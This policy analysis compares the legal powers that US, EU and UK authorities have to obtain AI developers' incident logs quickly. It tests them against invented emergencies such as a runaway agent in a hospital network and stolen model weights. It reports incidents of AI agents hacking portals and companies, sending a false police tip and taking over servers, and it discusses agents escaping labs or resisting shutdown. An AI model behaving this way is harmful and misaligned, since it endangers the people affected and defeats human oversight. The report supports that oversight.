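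Existing regulators' powers mostly apply to organisations that use AI models, but the developer holds most of the evidence in a serious incident. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The argument for relying on existing regulators is that they know where and how organisations use AI. A health regulator, for example, understands a hospital better than an AI specialist does.

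The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law as patchy, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. In an emergency, officials could lose a day working out which regulator has the power to demand information from the developer. If an agent escaped from a laboratory but had not yet touched personal data or a regulated service, there might be no regulator with that power. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act are a possible last resort.

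Smith objects that the October clause could cover developers anywhere in the world after little parliamentary scrutiny. She also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and would be harmed by delays in access to them. She cites research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

The concern about scrutiny is a good one, because putting the details in secondary legislation would postpone the debate, and Parliament can normally only accept or reject such legislation, not amend it. The figures on delays are weaker evidence against an emergency power. Releases were already late in Britain without an AI-specific law, and the comparison does not show which rules caused the extra delays in the EU. Having to hand over logs after a serious incident would also burden a developer much less than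 having to get approval before every release.

Voluntary access still has an advantage on the first day, because engineers who want to help can explain much more in a short time than lawyers could obtain. A developer that expects a binding demand soon also has a reason to cooperate voluntarily. The Institute would need to keep that cooperation if it gained powers of its own. Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment that referred to a proposed clause on inspection and enforcement powers for the Institute, according to UK Parliament. If a minister or an existing regulator held the emergency power instead, with the Institute as technical adviser, the Institute's scientists could keep working with developers without also deciding whether to punish them.

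The Information Commissioner's urgent notice would be a good model for the new power. It gives the company 24 hours to respond, requires the Commissioner to give reasons, and lets the company go to court without automatically suspending the deadline. An AI version could apply when officials reasonably suspect that a model has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm in the UK, whether or not personal data are involved. It should also require the developer to preserve its logs as soon as it receives the notice. Such a notice could be effective immediately against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. A developer with no British staff or assets could still ignore it, so the government should agree in advance with the US authorities how they would help to obtain the logs.

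## Comparing the powers with the hours available

Once officials know which developer to ask, they can choose among about twenty legal powers in the United States, the EU and the UK. Only Article 92 of the EU's AI Act comes with rules that explicitly mention a model's weights. Few of the powers could overcome a developer's determined refusal in less than a week.

In the table, L marks a time set by law, P marks a time seen in practice, and E marks an estimate. Estimates of the shortest deadlines assume that officials have prepared and the developer cooperates.

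| Power | Trigger | Records reached | Shortest deadline | Usual deadline | Added delay if refused | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: section 705 (expires 11 December 2026 unless renewed) | Link to national defense | Logs, reports, testimony | 1 day (E) | 30 to 45 days (E) | A week or more (E) | Uncertain |
| US: CIRCIA subpoena (not in force) | Unreported cyber incident | The missing report, probably logs | More than 6 days after the company recognises the incident (L) | About 12 days (E) | Weeks (E) | No |
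| US: state AI reporting laws | Critical safety incident | A short account | 24 hours (L) | 72 hours or 15 days (L) | Weeks (E) | No |
| US: FTC demand | Suspected breach of consumer or competition law | Logs, answers, testimony | 1 day (E) | Weeks (E) | Up to 40 days for a petition (L), then court | Uncertain |
| US: sector examiners | Regulated industry | Records of the regulated work | Same day (E) | 24 hours to 30 days (P) | Weeks (E) | Rarely |
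| US: search warrant | Probable evidence of a crime | Stored records, including messages | Hours (E) | 10 days in the Twitter case (P) | 7 days in the same case (P) | Uncertain |
| US: grand jury subpoena | Possible crime | Documents, testimony, basic account details | Same day (E) | Days or weeks (P) | A week or more (E) | Uncertain |
| US: foreign-intelligence order | Foreign power or its agent | Messages and stored data | At once in an emergency (L) | Days to weeks (E) | 156 days in the Yahoo case (P) | No |
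| EU: Article 91 request | Checking compliance with the AI Act | Documents, logs, written answers | 1 working day (E) | Not public | At least 21 days before a fine (L) | No |
| EU: Article 92 evaluation | Systemic risk or insufficient answers | The model itself | About a week (E) | No public case | At least 21 days before a fine (L) | Yes |
| EU: Article 75a decision | Supervision of an AI product | Records, staff and premises in the EU | 1 day (E) | No public case | Days to weeks (E) | Uncertain |
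| EU: e-Evidence order | Criminal case | Users' data | 8 hours (L) | 10 days (L) | Weeks (E) | No |
| EU: financial, cyber, data and platform laws | A firm or data the law covers | Records of the covered activity | 24 hours, for TikTok (P) | 20 days, for DeepSeek (P) | Weeks (E) | Rarely |
| UK: Information Commissioner | Personal data | Logs, lists, premises | 24 hours, or immediate inspection (L) | 28 days (L) | Days to weeks (E) | Only to check data protection |
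| UK: Ofcom | Online safety | Information and test results | 1 day (E), or 7 for remote viewing (L) | 4 days, for X (P) | 6 months to a fine, for 4chan (P) | Staff can watch a model run |
| UK: financial regulators | Supervised firm | The firm's records | Immediately (L) | Days (E) | Days to weeks (E) | No |
| UK: National Security and Investment Act | An acquisition | Documents and evidence | 1 day (E) | Weeks (E) | Weeks (E) | Uncertain |
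| UK: interception warrant | National security or serious crime | Messages | On service (L) | Days (E) | Weeks (E) | No |
| UK: police search warrant | Suspected crime | Data accessible from UK premises | Hours (E) | Days (E) | Little for a search, more if the data are abroad (E) | Uncertain |

### Time lost before anyone asks

These times start only when an authority knows about the incident and who is responsible. In 2026, learning this often took longer than the demand itself would have taken. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal, then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

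An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A strict reporting duty would have saved only days, because most of the delay came before detection and shortening it required better monitoring. In the Australian case, OpenAI already knew about the incident, so the same duty could have saved most of the month's delay.

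The new state laws may not help much. Illinois will join New York in requiring reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027, but Fischer and Presta note that its definition is essentially as narrow. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet their reporting threshold. Companies listed on US stock markets must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). That disclosure describes the incident and its likely financial impact, so officials would still have to ask for the logs.

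### Three cases against the clock

The next table applies the elapsed-time sum to three invented incidents, using the binding power that suits each best. The delays after a refusal come from the Twitter case (P) for the first two incidents and from the AI Act (L) for the third. All other stages are estimates.

| Stage | Active agent: warrant | Stolen weights: warrant | Harmful capability: Article 92 |
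|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 hour | 12 hours | 2 days |
| Choosing and approving | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 days |
| Serving | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Waiting | 2 hours | 24 hours | 4 days |
| Analysing | 90 minutes | 12 hours | 10 days |
| Total if the developer complies | 8 hours | 55 hours | 20 days |
| Time available | 6 hours | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Total after a refusal | 176 hours | 223 hours | At least 41 days |

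**An active agent.** Suppose an agent is spreading through a hospital group's network, and engineers think they have six hours before it reaches intensive care. Even a fast warrant would take two hours too long. The EU's eight-hour emergency order and the UK's 24-hour notice would also take too long.

A telephone call could work. If the hospital notices after an hour, officials take 15 minutes to reach the developer, its engineers take an hour to find the agent, and everyone needs another half hour to understand the answer, the total is two and three-quarter hours. That leaves more than three hours to stop the agent. Officials can email a preservation request during the call and have a prosecutor start on the warrant.

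All of this depends on the developer's consent. If nobody answers, the hospital can disconnect its own machines, and a cloud company may agree to cut off the agent's servers. An emergency search without a warrant is a last resort, since police might not find the right machine in time.

Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied a model's weights out of its network, and officials want to warn others within three days. The thief could be a foreign government. Former officials told Congress that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

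A warrant fits this case well because the theft is clearly a crime. Officials could use it to get network and access logs in 55 hours, leaving 17 hours to write and send warnings. They would want to warn cloud companies, which could look for someone running the model, and other developers, which the thieves may target next. A grand jury subpoena would be about as fast, but its secrecy rules could hinder the warnings.

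The authority depends on the developer's consent at first, because the developer may be the only one who knows about the theft. California does not require a report until someone is hurt, and CIRCIA is not yet in force. The EU's code of practice allows five days for the first report, which is two days too long. British officials would probably have to hear about the theft from the developer or the Americans.

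**A harmful capability.** Suppose an outside researcher finds that a model on sale in Europe gives unusually good help with designing a pathogen, and plans to publish in 30 days. Officials need to test the model. Because the danger is a systemic risk, the AI Office could go straight to an Article 92 evaluation and could have results ten days before publication. But if the developer refused access, the researcher would publish before the AI Office could impose a fine.

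In the United States, the government could use section 705, while it remains in force, to order the developer to run specified tests and report the output. Access to the weights would probably need the developer's agreement. In the UK, the AI Security Institute would need the developer's agreement for everything. If testers in either country already had access to the model, they could skip most of the first ten days.

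### Testing agreements and the cryptography disclosures

The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Its successor is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that this centre and the National Security Agency also test models before release under a voluntary executive order from June 2026.

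The 2024 agreements were for research, testing and evaluation. They would be more useful in an emergency if developers also promised to name a contact who is always on duty, keep a sealed copy of any model involved in an incident, and hand over a first set of logs within a day. A developer could still break these promises, but its engineers and lawyers would already have worked out how to keep them.

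A case from December 2026 shows that voluntary sharing can work well. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government used the findings in its 2 December announcement, which urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods rely on different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses.

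A demand could not easily have produced this result, because officials would not have known what to ask for and government cryptographers needed explanations as well as files. The companies also had good reason to cooperate, since the weaknesses affected their own systems, which they now plan to convert by mid-2027.

But outsiders cannot calculate how long the two companies took to report the weaknesses. The companies wrote that they had reported them "promptly", but that they would not publish exact discovery timelines. It is sensible to keep the methods secret from attackers, but the government should still have the dates so that it can check how long the companies took. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that, despite coordination with officials, a week of conflicting warnings caused confusion and rattled markets.

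The companies had less to lose here than in most incidents. They had found a flaw in other people's mathematics, whereas a developer whose agent has attacked a hospital has to report its own failure.

### Ways to cut the delay

In the stolen-weights case, a demand drafted in advance might cut the time needed to choose a power and approve its use from six hours to two. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department set up a task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. The task force may also make it easier for department officials to choose a power.

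Having a 24-hour contact at both governments and developers would save more time in the first few hours. OpenAI emailed Australia's public inbox, which suggests that governments need to publish a number for developers to call. Developers need one too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers create channels for reports from outsiders affected by their agents.

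Preservation should start without an official having to ask. GovAI wants reporting laws to specify which data developers must keep. The October guidance includes collecting and retaining evidence among its ten voluntary practices. Its definition of a "control incident" would be a good trigger for a binding rule. The definition covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. OpenAI's server takeover in early July would very likely have met it. The rule would also need a trigger for misuse, because the definition excludes actions that an attacker instructed an agent to take.

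AI regulators could borrow two further ideas from nuclear regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant site, with the same immediate access as regular employees. Plants must also switch on a data link to the commission within an hour of declaring an alert or a more serious emergency. The link sends selected readings, such as temperatures and radiation levels, while the operators keep working. An AI developer's link could show which models are running, whether a halt order has worked and how much data is leaving the network, without sending anyone's conversations.

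Resident inspectors would not cost much because there are so few leading developers. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock needs at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. Six companies would need about 30 inspectors. An inspector could see at once whether an agent was still running, which would make the six-hour case workable. But AI developers, unlike nuclear plants, do not need a licence, so Congress would have to require access or the companies would have to agree to it. The government would also need to rotate inspectors regularly so that they did not become too close to the company.

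The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, is a better model for the weeks after an incident. It makes the airline and the aircraft manufacturer "parties" to an investigation. They supply engineers who help establish the facts, but lawyers cannot take part, and the board does its own analysis. If the parties withhold evidence, the board can subpoena it.

The same arrangement could suit an AI incident, since METR's investigators needed OpenAI's engineers to explain its systems but had no power to make the company hand over data. The developer might steer the investigation towards the explanation it prefers. Investigators could reduce this risk by making the victim a party as well and collecting its logs separately. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

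### Exercises have tested cooperation

No published government exercise appears to have tested a binding demand for an AI developer's logs. The closest are two voluntary tabletop exercises, or discussions of a simulated incident, that CISA held in 2024. The first, in June, lasted four hours and included more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies. About 150 people joined the second in September. CISA used both to write a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025.

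CISA also runs Cyber Storm, a large national exercise on cyberattacks. The 2024 exercise included a scenario about cloud security, and staff drew their findings from observation, questionnaires and meetings afterwards. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) concluded that companies might report attacks sooner if the government shared information more widely and quickly. This probably applies to AI incidents too, because a developer that gets a useful warning back within hours has a reason to report the next incident.

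The October guidance recommends that developers run drills for control incidents, including reporting. Governments could take part by sending a developer a practice demand for a fictional agent's logs on a Saturday and timing each stage of the elapsed-time sum. The measurements could then replace many of the estimates in this section's tables.

### New powers proposed since July 2026

Members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack within days. *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down frontier models. In the six-hour case, an order to stop the agent would be more useful than an order to produce its logs, but officials would still need to know which model to stop and whether the order had worked.

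A Senate proposal comes closer to a power to demand information. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Merken and Scarcella report that one proposal would let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm. Such evidence could include safeguard settings and test results. To be useful in an emergency, the final text would also have to mention incident logs and set a deadline in hours.

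According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), the AI Incident Reporting Act, an earlier House bill from June, would require developers to report incidents within seven days of discovering them. These include attempts by a model to get around controls or resist shutdown. The Commerce Department would have another 48 hours to tell Congress about the most dangerous cases, and could check compliance and impose fines of up to $2 million. The bill would cover far more near misses than California's law, but seven days is too long for the first two cases.

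Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack someone. The bill might indirectly help investigators, who could get a warrant more easily if an accidental attack by an agent were a crime.

Other proposals would reveal more about developers in general. In September, ten House members urged their leaders to advance several bills, including one that would have the FTC set public reporting standards for training data and algorithms (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*). OpenAI asked Congress that month for mandatory incident reporting and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

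The White House has created no new legal power. Its Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The British government's clause of 19 October on inspecting and testing AI companies is the most direct new power that any of the three governments has proposed, though it would need further regulations.

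### Objections to a stronger power

A government could use an emergency power to harass a developer it dislikes or to collect trade secrets. The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic makes this risk more concrete. Congress could reduce it by limiting each demand to one incident and a few days of logs, requiring written reasons, and giving the developer a hearing before a judge within a day. The government could also publish how many demands it makes each year. These limits would prevent most abuse, but if a court later ruled against the government, officials would still know what they had read.

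Thieves could also steal the evidence from the government. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a theft of FBI data in September 2026. Two months later, President Trump acknowledged that hackers had broken into an FBI crime database (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear*). The next day, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a break-in at an unclassified system used by US intelligence agencies.

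This is a strong argument against giving the government copies of weights, something the standard request avoids, but a weaker one against handing over logs, because logs lose much of their value to a thief once the victims have changed their passwords. Officials can also read the most sensitive logs, such as those with working attack code, on the developer's premises.

Developers might also write less candid reports. Hoefer points out that a report on what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to an investigator. Engineers who expect the FTC to read their messages may stop writing things down. According to Emergent, the Super Intelligence Force advised agencies in November to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to report incidents. GovAI recommends a trial of similar protections.

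Air crash law has a narrower solution that would suit AI incidents better. People suing over a crash cannot use the safety board's report as evidence, but they can still prove the same facts from other sources. CIRCIA protects companies' reports in much the same way, and Congress could extend that protection to reports of AI incidents. A developer could then admit a mistake in a report on the first day without its opponents being able to use that report as evidence.
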